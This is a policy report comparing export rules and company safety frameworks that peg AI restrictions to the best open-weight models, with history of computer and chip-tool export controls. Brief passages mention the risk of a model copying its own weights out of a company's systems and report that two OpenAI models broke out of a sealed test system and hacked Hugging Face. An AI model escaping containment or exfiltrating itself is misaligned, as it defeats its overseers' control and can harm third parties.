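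Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a company adds another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but the company needs no licence because the extra training is within the allowance. If the company adds 3 × 10^25 instead, it needs a licence.

The derived model didn't have to be published, so the allowance gave companies that built on open models an advantage over those that trained from scratch, which had no such allowance. If N had risen to 4 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 10^26 operations, equal to the original threshold for an entire model. A company could have used that much computation to improve an open model in private and then exported the result freely, even if it was now better than any open model.

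A similar advantage applied to synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model generates to train another. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished data from a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. The total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the new model falls under the entry. If the company had generated the same data with an open-weight model, it would have counted only its own 4 × 10^25 operations plus those used to generate the data.

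Other parts of the rule also referred to 4E091, so raising the line would have affected more than exports of weights. Data-centre operators with special approval to import chips needed permission to train, outside the partner countries, a model covered by the entry. Companies that bought chips under the main exception for partner countries had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training such models. If a strong open model had raised the line, both limits would have loosened, and companies could have trained larger models abroad.

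### The withdrawal of May 2025

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department began to withdraw the rule on May 13. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, and the department said it planned to issue a formal notice and a replacement rule.

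According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, the formal notice had not appeared when the firm wrote its post, so the text of the regulations was unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security included a regulation rescinding the rule in its list of planned rules. On June 30, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Mayer Brown (2026) still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

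4E091 contains the most detailed pegged exemption any government has written, but it provides no evidence about how such an exemption works in practice, because exporters never had to prove that a model was below the threshold and no open model ever changed that threshold.

### The EU's exemption from security duties

The European exemption is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

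Under the sixth commitment, signatories agree to protect a model's weights against theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release throughout the model's life, until its developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are publicly available for download.

An exempt developer no longer has to decide which kinds of attacker to defend against, or to meet the code's objectives for storing weights, limiting access and screening staff. Those objectives also cover the risk that a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems. A more capable open model gives thieves little reason to steal the closed one, but it does not affect whether the closed one would copy itself out, so the argument for the exemption does not apply to that risk.

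The other nine commitments still apply. The developer must identify the model's risks, test it, decide whether the risks are acceptable, put safeguards in place, send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents. A chatbot weaker than the best open model must therefore still be tested for dangerous biological knowledge and loss of control. This limited exemption fits the argument from availability better than a general one would, since the developer must still address harms that don't depend on theft.

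Article 55 of the Act still requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk, and a voluntary code cannot repeal it. The exemption suggests that a signatory can meet this requirement for an outclassed model without the code's detailed measures. Some basic security would presumably still be necessary, if only because the same computers often hold the developer's newer models.

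The European wording is much shorter and less specific than the American. It compares capabilities directly, so inefficient training and secret algorithms don't affect whether a model is exempt. But it doesn't specify a benchmark or a way to combine several. Suppose a closed model is worse than the best open one at writing and mathematics but better at hacking. It may be inferior on an average of all tests, and therefore exempt. But if "inferior" means inferior in every respect that matters for the risk, the developer must go on protecting it. The second reading makes more sense for a security rule, because a thief who wants the model for hacking would still have a reason to steal it.

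If a model equals the best open one, the commitment still applies because the model isn't inferior to it. A tie has the same result under the American rule.

The exemption probably has little effect on a developer's newest model. A large closed developer trains its flagship to outperform every other model and has commercial reasons to guard the weights. The developer would be foolish to leave them unprotected early in training, when the model is still weaker than the best open model, and wait until it pulls ahead. The exemption matters more for older models that are still in service, and for smaller developers whose best model has never surpassed the best open one.

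### The wider definition in the AI Act

The AI Act uses a different comparison to decide which models these duties apply to. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Those models can be open or closed. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that figure as technology develops, and a developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

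This definition also covers open-weight models. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but a developer loses that exemption if its model poses systemic risk. The duties then apply even though the developer can't recall the weights.

The two European comparisons can apply to the same model. Suppose the most advanced model scores 100, the best open model scores 94, and a company has a closed model that scores 92 and took more than 10^25 operations to train. The law presumes that the company's model poses systemic risk. The company can argue that its model is too far below 100 to count as high-impact. If that argument fails, the model is subject to all the duties, but the company can use the code's exemption from the security commitment because 92 is below 94.

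Now suppose that closed developers advance to 130, open developers publish nothing new, and the company releases a model that scores 95. The model is far behind the most advanced ones, so the company has a much better case for removing it from the Act's systemic-risk category. If the Commission rejects that case, the company must protect the weights in full, because the code's exemption requires a stronger open model and none exists.

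### The American orders of June 2026

In the year after BIS dropped the Diffusion rule, the US government's concern shifted from where companies stored weights to what the newest models could do. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) begins the public part of the story in mid-April, when Anthropic announced that it considered one of its models too powerful for general release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on June 3 President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing new models before release.

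The order calls the models at issue "covered frontier models." According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to designate, and the government may classify the benchmarking process used to designate them. An exporter could attempt the Note 2 calculation with public information, but a developer that can't see the order's tests can't estimate when its model might stop being covered, whether or not the agency takes open models into account.

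In the same month, the Commerce Department issued a licence order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that led Anthropic to switch both models off. According to Mayer Brown, the order was new in that Commerce treated access to a model as an export and seemed to claim control over the model itself. The Diffusion rule had covered only weights.

Under the Diffusion rule, a customer in India could have used a controlled model through an app, and a foreign engineer working for an American company could have handled its weights in the United States without a licence. The June order stopped the customer from using the model and, as written, also applied to the engineer.

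The order also differed from a pegged rule because it named two models and set no level at which the restriction would lapse. If a developer had published an equally capable open model the following week, Anthropic would still have needed a licence until Commerce lifted the restriction. The department lifted the ban on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic had adjusted the model's protections. A pegged exemption would have depended only on what other models were available, regardless of those protections.

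### The July talks on a release cap

In July 2026 the Washington Post reported talks about making it easier to release American open-weight models that are no more capable than the leading Chinese ones. This would be a release cap with those Chinese models as the baseline. Unlike the two June orders, the policy under discussion had no legal force.

The case for it applies the argument from availability to open releases. An American model may also give businesses an alternative to depending on a Chinese supplier. But NTIA's objection that one unsafe open model is not a reason to publish another still applies.

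A cap based on Chinese models differs from one based on all open models because China's leading models may not all be open. If officials counted a closed Chinese model, an American company could publish a model stronger than any people can already download, and the company could no longer justify the release by arguing that equally strong models were already available. To avoid that, the cap would have to count only Chinese models with published weights.

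Counting only Chinese releases would also change who can raise the limit. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 94 and the cap allows American models up to that score. An American company with a model at 96 would have to wait until a Chinese open model reached 96. American releases would not raise the limit directly, but a Chinese developer could download an American open model that scores 94, improve it to 95 and publish it, which would raise the limit to 95. If Chinese developers stopped publishing open models, the limit would stay at its last level, however far closed models advanced.

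A cap like this would have an effect only if the government imposed a licence requirement, a review or at least informal pressure on American open models above it but not on those below. The Diffusion rule did not restrict the publication of weights, even for the strongest models.

### The unpublished August framework

On August 4, officials showed companies the voluntary framework that the June order required. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. As reported, the framework has no pegged exemption or release cap. Any comparison it makes is with the most advanced models, as in the AI Act, though the Act also applies to open models.

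Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" in the unpublished framework. The term could cover only the best model, every model within some distance of it, or the leaders on a particular test, such as one of hacking ability. If three closed models score 100, 98 and 93, the first reading covers only the top model, while a reading that includes everything within five points covers the top two. A company whose model scores 98 needs to know which reading applies, and officials could switch between them without telling anyone outside the process.

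Fortune adds that outsiders didn't know which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. A source told the magazine that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers worried that such frameworks could affect the structure of the market. Their exemption from review doesn't remove that worry, because an exempt company can still be left off the list of partners.

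Congress asked for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules in the law under which BIS regulates exports. BIS quoted those words in the Diffusion rule and gave exporters four months to prepare. The August framework, which is based on the June order, gives companies much less certainty. Secrecy may have one advantage, because a developer can't easily train a model to score just below a threshold it doesn't know.

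The exemption for open models was unsettled from the start. Mitchell reports that at the August 4 meeting, attended by executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among others, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its leading models had broken out of a sealed test system and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Both models were closed, so their escape is weak evidence about open ones, but it shows why officials wanted tests before release.

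If the government extends the review, it will have to decide which open models to include. It could treat every state-of-the-art model alike, as the AI Act does, or it could use the idea from July and review only open models that are stronger than the best Chinese ones. The second option would make the release cap part of the framework.

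## Company safety frameworks that look at rivals' models

AI developers also compare models when they apply their own rules. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they intend to have in place before releasing a model with those capabilities. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

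Four of the main American developers take other companies' models into account in their safety frameworks. None of them uses the baseline as this report defines it, because they compare their models with closed rivals as well as open ones. They also mostly use the comparison to set their safeguards, not to define which models are dangerous.

### Fixed thresholds for danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. Because that baseline is fixed, a later open-weight model can't change the rating. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures added harm relative to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its biological thresholds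 relative to the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools available in 2021, 30 can do it with the best open-weight model, and 32 can do it with a new closed model. The closed model adds 27 successes compared with 2021 but only 2 compared with what people can already download. Under a framework that uses a fixed date for comparison, the model counts as dangerous because of the 27 added successes. The company may then cite the marginal risk, the 2 added successes, when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

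Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is less consistent. It covers only outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", which is also a fixed comparison. But it defines an uplift study, one of its tests for danger, as an experiment whose control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. In the example, such a study would find an effect of 2 instead of 27, and the model might never get a high rating. A strong open-weight model could therefore raise Meta's threshold for danger, even though the framework has no clause about lowering safeguards.

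### What lets a company adjust its safeguards

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit clause. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability (Critical is the higher level) in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

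In its public summary of the clause, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". The framework itself also counts a system that a rival has developed but not released. The argument from availability doesn't support counting unreleased systems, because a criminal can't switch to a model that its developer keeps in-house.

Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". That means other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The clause's conditions don't apply to this review, so a rival's weak safeguards could lead the group to judge OpenAI's planned safeguards sufficient from the start, and OpenAI would have no adjustment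 to announce.

When Google DeepMind assesses a model that could help with misuse, it also routinely considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights than it normally recommends, for example if the protection matches what other developers give similar models.

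Google DeepMind does not consider other companies' models when deciding on deployment safeguards for models that might speed up AI research or escape human control. This fits the limits of the argument from availability, because a rival's careless release does not prevent an accident with Google's own model. But Google still considers rivals' models when deciding how to secure the weights of these models, even though it notes that this security also helps stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. The EU's code has the same weakness as Google's framework.

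Anthropic's policy, by contrast, has no clause for lowering a particular safeguard. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but still wants to proceed, partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors. It must also explain how much the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of proceeding, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

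Anthropic sets a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on rivals for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It plans to keep its existing protections or replace them with equally robust ones. Under the current policy, an equally capable open-weight model would not justify dropping those protections, though Anthropic could amend the policy.

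Meta identifies a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and uses it to anticipate risks and choose tests. It also considers test results and reported incidents from other relevant models when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. If a model reaches the high threshold, Meta must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment, with no exception based on what rivals have done. Its numerical targets include refusing or responding safely at least 80% of the time on one test of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to get round the safeguards.

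| Framework | When the comparison matters | Models compared | Who decides | What the company must disclose about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Any frontier developer's | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
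| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its small contribution | Relevant competitors' | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | The comparison, its role, the benefits and Anthropic's advocacy |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have weak safeguards or security | Any publicly available model | The "appropriate governance function" | Nothing specific |
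| Meta, April 2026 | Choosing tests and judging the remaining risk | A reference class of its own and others' models | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Test results for the reference class |

The Trust in Anthropic's row is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. Requiring its approval is the strongest check in the table, because executives or internal staff can make the decision at the other three companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls Google's new governance section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

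Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the excuse for such a model as "you should see the other guy". Readers of Anthropic's reports should at least be able to tell when the company is making that argument, while readers of Google's disclosures might not know that another company's model had affected the decision.

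### How the clauses have changed

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it and that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing models above "medium risk". The clause was still part of OpenAI's rules in May 2026, when the company published a separate document on legal compliance. That document described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

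OpenAI then had to apply the framework to a model called Astra. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. New monitoring was adding about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and that it required stronger safeguards. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards.

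A developer in OpenAI's position has little use for the clause, because it can't point to an equally capable rival if its own model is the strongest. The clause is more useful to a company that reaches a dangerous capability second.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". A footnote already allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

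The new version also had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, and some of these make Anthropic's safeguards stronger. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
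- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, whether or not the model is highly capable. It won't necessarily delay anything in this case.

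The first commitment works much like a pegged rule that a company applies to itself, with "significant" as the margin. But the restriction can lapse as soon as a closed competitor catches up, perhaps long before anyone can download a similar model. The second commitment requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless company prevents it from applying. Even then, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to follow that company, and an April 2026 revision made clear that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too.

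Meta's 2026 revision of its framework made it easier for a model to count as dangerous but weakened the consequences. The earlier standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A company could argue that its model did not meet this standard if an equally capable open-weight model existed. Meta replaced this with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard, which a model can meet even when others could make the same contribution. Meta also changed the required response from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high threshold, and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold.

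### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. The study behind the release, by Wallace and colleagues, is the clearest case of a company using open-weight models as a baseline for a release decision.

OpenAI would have learned little about the risk from an ordinary safety test, since users can retrain an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the worst case. They trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might, and then compared those versions with other models in tests.

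OpenAI compared a specially trained version of gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had rated below High in both areas. The specially trained version performed worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below High. The study also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but did not substantially advance it.

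The second comparison resembles a release cap with a margin, because it allowed a small increase over the baseline. But gpt-oss also had to pass the comparison with o3, which addressed a fixed threshold and would have had the same result if no other open-weight model had existed. OpenAI did not need its clause about rivals, because that clause concerns safeguards for models at High or above.

The comparison with o3, OpenAI's frontier closed model, left little room for error because gpt-oss-120b came so close to it on practical biological troubleshooting. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on whether OpenAI had rated its closed models correctly, and also on how well the researchers had imitated an attacker. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's full capability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use models. When they do, OpenAI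 can't add safeguards to the copies of gpt-oss that people already have.

A harder case would be an open-weight model that reached OpenAI's High capability threshold when an equally capable one was already available. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a High model, but users can remove most safeguards from downloaded weights. The clause about rivals might lower the requirement, but OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It is hard to see how it could do that once both sets of weights were public. The gpt-oss decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would use the baseline to justify such a release.

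### Grounds for open releases in 2026

The frameworks that applied to American open releases in 2026 did not require developers to stay at or below the baseline. Google DeepMind's framework lets it accept less security for a model's weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This exception is separate from the comparison with other models, so Google could use it to publish a model stronger than any existing open one.

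Meta treats open release as one of several kinds of deployment and adjusts its tests to each. If it is considering publishing weights, it must train the model further in the dangerous area to estimate its maximum capability there, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It must also assume that attackers will retrain the model. A model at the high threshold would need safeguards that still work after such retraining. In practice, this probably limits open release to models that Meta rates moderate or lower, which is closer to a fixed threshold than to a release cap.

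Meta's reports must include test results for the reference class, so readers can see how a new open model compares with existing ones and may be able to tell whether it raises the baseline. Meta has to update the report if it later publishes the weights of a model it first released as closed. OpenAI treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a new review.

### The least careful developer

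Fortune named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in its account of the objections to OpenAI's clause. The worry is that if each company may adjust its safeguards to what others do, all of their safeguards can end up nearly as weak as those of the least careful developer.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent such "a race to the bottom". Suppose its safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 25% and still be more protective, though it would also have to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. A third company could then compare itself with OpenAI's weaker safeguards, and a series of such steps might add up to a large change.

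The requirement is even weaker when the rival's model is open-weight. If users can remove its safeguards completely, they provide almost no protection, so almost anything OpenAI does is more protective. The decision to relax safeguards then depends on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk. Williams and colleagues' three conditions for relaxing safeguards would be a good test of that judgement, but OpenAI doesn't commit to checking any of them.

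Google's security rule allows the company to consider its protection adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, but the rule doesn't specify which others. If three similar models have strong, moderate and weak security, Google could choose the weak one for comparison.

A closed rival may also improve its safeguards later or withdraw its model, so the reason for an adjustment can disappear. OpenAI's clause doesn't provide for restoring the original safeguards when that happens. This matters less with an open-weight rival, because the model remains available.

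The companies reply that safeguards lose much of their effect when only some developers use them. Google DeepMind argues that certain measures have much less social value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its recommended security levels will be effective only if everyone applies them. If an equally capable model is free to download, an expensive filter on a closed model may only send misusers to the free one.

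Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument doesn't depend on an equal model being available to anyone. It could justify releasing a model well above the baseline, which a pegged rule would not allow, if less careful competitors were close behind.

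The first argument is the argument from availability applied to safeguards, so it is similarly weak for monitoring and for harm that occurs without misuse. The second depends on a company's prediction that it will use its position to reduce risk. Since the company also profits from staying ahead, it seems reasonable to require at least approval by people outside its management, as Anthropic does when the argument plays a major role.

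Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour common standards for the industry. Such standards would remove much of the reason to copy a careless competitor with closed models, because that competitor would have to improve too. They would help less with a dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

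## Export controls on computers and chip tools tied to what is available abroad

Decades before BIS wrote its rule on model weights, American officials were adjusting export controls to match what foreigners could already buy. The Commerce Department sometimes formally tested whether a product was available abroad. For the fastest computers, presidents mostly just raised a performance limit as ordinary machines got faster, which requires much less evidence than a formal test.

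### The foreign-availability test

The foreign availability test comes from section 5(f) of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Foreign availability exists when buyers abroad can already get enough of a comparable item from outside the United States to make the American control ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, part 768 of the export regulations, sets out the details. The procedure covers only national security controls and excludes encryption products that the government once classed as munitions.

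Anyone can allege foreign availability and ask BIS to lift a control. A company whose licence application was refused has 90 days to allege foreign availability and ask for that licence alone. Technical committees that advise the government can also certify that an item is available abroad, and the Secretary of Commerce can open a case without a request.

The evidence has to establish four things:

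1. The item is available in fact, because the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
2. The source is outside US jurisdiction.
3. The quantity is large enough to defeat the control. For countries on the regulation's list of controlled countries, such as Russia and China, that means enough to meet their military needs.
4. The quality is comparable. BIS looks at function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

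Useful evidence includes catalogues, sales receipts, trade-fair exhibits and eyewitness reports of the item in use. If BIS thinks the claim is plausible, it publishes a notice and asks other departments and the intelligence agencies for information. It then makes a recommendation to the Secretary, who must decide within four months of the case opening.

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce removes the licence requirement or approves the licence. It also decontrols similar but less sophisticated items. A pegged exemption likewise covers closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

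The President can override the finding if dropping the control would harm national security. An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. The President can extend it by up to twelve months if the talks are progressing. After that, BIS must drop the control unless the foreign supply has ended. A company can appeal against a negative finding but not against an override.

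An American release could have raised the threshold under the 2025 exemption for model weights. Part 768, by contrast, counts only foreign sources, so an American company can't create foreign availability by selling or publishing its own product. BIS can also recommend restoring a control if the foreign supply ends.

Congress replaced most of the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which kept existing regulations in force until officials changed them. The new Act includes a policy statement that unilateral US controls are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources. Part 768 was still in the regulations in May 2026, apparently with few updates. It cites the 1979 Act as its authority, and its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies. A company could still file a claim, but it would be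 relying on deadlines from the mostly repealed 1979 Act.

### Personal computers in 1989

In July 1989 the Commerce Department loosened export controls on personal computers in the class of IBM's PC AT after finding that comparable machines were available abroad. It stopped requiring special licences for sales to non-communist countries and recommended that CoCom, the 17-country committee that coordinated Western export controls, drop its ban on sales to the Soviet bloc. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989), the United States had been the only member still objecting to such sales.

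Commerce had found suppliers of similar computers in 11 countries. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* adds that there were 70 vendors outside CoCom, and that the Soviet bloc had obtained machines made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. Commerce also had evidence that companies were assembling the computers in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. One of its regional directors told the Los Angeles Times that it would be silly to recommend against American sales to countries already making the product.

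Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected publicly that the decision would give the Soviet Union "significant capabilities they do not now possess." Pentagon officials worried that the Soviets would link large numbers of the machines into networks for research and logistics. The evidence reported at the time doesn't fully resolve that worry, because it included the number of countries and vendors but not the number of computers. It is unclear whether seventy small vendors could have supplied as many machines as the Soviet military wanted.

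Commerce acted anyway, after departments had argued about the policy for 18 months. A formal change of policy would have needed the Pentagon's approval, but the Commerce Secretary could decide alone that the computers were already available. President Bush supported the decision, which took effect on August 15. More powerful models stayed under control, including, according to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*, the Macintosh II and IBM machines with Intel's 80386 processor.

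The department's Office of Foreign Availability later helped raise another computer limit, from 12.5 million to 67 million theoretical operations per second. Tech Monitor reports that the higher limit did not automatically apply to countries under CoCom restrictions. If the allies hadn't agreed on it within four months, the United States would have had to act alone.

### Etching tools in 2015

The other case concerns plasma etching equipment, which removes material from a silicon wafer to form a chip's circuits. American companies needed a licence to sell the more precise versions to China. On July 16, 2014, the trade association SEMI claimed that Chinese manufacturers were already making comparable tools.

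Chinese tools counted as comparable under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) only if they produced features of 65 nanometres or less and the results varied by no more than 10% across a wafer, on a standard statistical measure. BIS gave the public 15 days to submit product names, production and sales figures, and test results on Chinese tools that Americans had imported.

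BIS staff then went to China, where they visited a company that made the equipment and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made tool. The under secretary decided on February 4, 2015, that all four criteria were met, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2015). BIS prepared a proposal to remove the equipment from the international control list kept under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary forum where governments now coordinate these controls. In May, a rule in the Federal Register made the tools eligible for a licence exception covering civilian customers.

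Officials had seen a Chinese tool working in a Chinese factory, which is much better evidence than most arguments about foreign technology have. The decision came almost five months after the case opened, about a month later than the regulations allow. Companies waited ten months for the exception, counting from SEMI's claim.

That is slow compared with the 4 to 7 month gap AISI measured for cyber skills. If a closed developer filed a claim on the day an open model caught up, and the government took as long as it did over etching tools, the closed model would probably be well behind the open ones by the time its developer got any relief.

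### The computer limit, from 195 to 190,000

For the fastest computers, the US government used a general performance limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces its early history. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to control about ten of the fastest machines by name. The first limit the Commerce Department publicly proposed, in December 1988, matched the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s.

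From 1991 the limit was based on composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate this measure from a computer's hardware without running any software. Manufacturers soon complained that the limit was out of date. On Bill Clinton's first visit to Silicon Valley after winning the presidency, a Silicon Graphics employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations had passed it. His administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but agreed with Japan on 1,500.

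In January 1996 the US government divided the world into four tiers, which GAO, Congress's audit office, describes in *Export Controls* (1998). Computer exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2 countries needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For tier 3, which included Russia and China, the limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. The government essentially banned sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran.

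| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers, under the same agreement |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Tier 3, including Russia and China |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 | Countries of concern |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 | China, India and Russia, among others |
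| From January 2002 | 190,000 | The same countries |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. The official reason was usually the spread of ordinary equipment. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), for example, cited servers and workstations that manufacturers were selling by the million.

Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was military, often without the information the government had. After the change, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998 by requiring companies to notify Commerce before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

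### The lower and upper bounds

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study started from three premises: some important military problems need very fast computers, some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. If any of these is false, a limit is either unnecessary or unenforceable.

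From these premises they derived a range in which a workable limit must lie. Let U be the performance of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control, and F the performance of the most powerful computer available in the countries of concern. The lower bound is the larger of the two:

L = max(U, F)

A limit below L burdens exporters without stopping anyone. Each military application needs some minimum computing power, and the upper bound is the smallest of these minimums that is above L. A higher limit would allow exports of computers powerful enough for an application that the government could have protected.

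Whether a computer's export could be controlled depended on its power, size and price, how easily owners could upgrade it, how many units existed and how the manufacturer sold them. Workstations sold by the thousand through dealers were harder to track than a few huge machines that needed the maker's engineers. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a widely sold model became uncontrollable two years after its launch, though they thought one year might be more accurate for some models.

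For mid-1995 they put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of applications, including sensor development and radar processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit of 7,000 would therefore give up control of very few applications beyond those already lost, while a limit above 10,000 would give up control of many.

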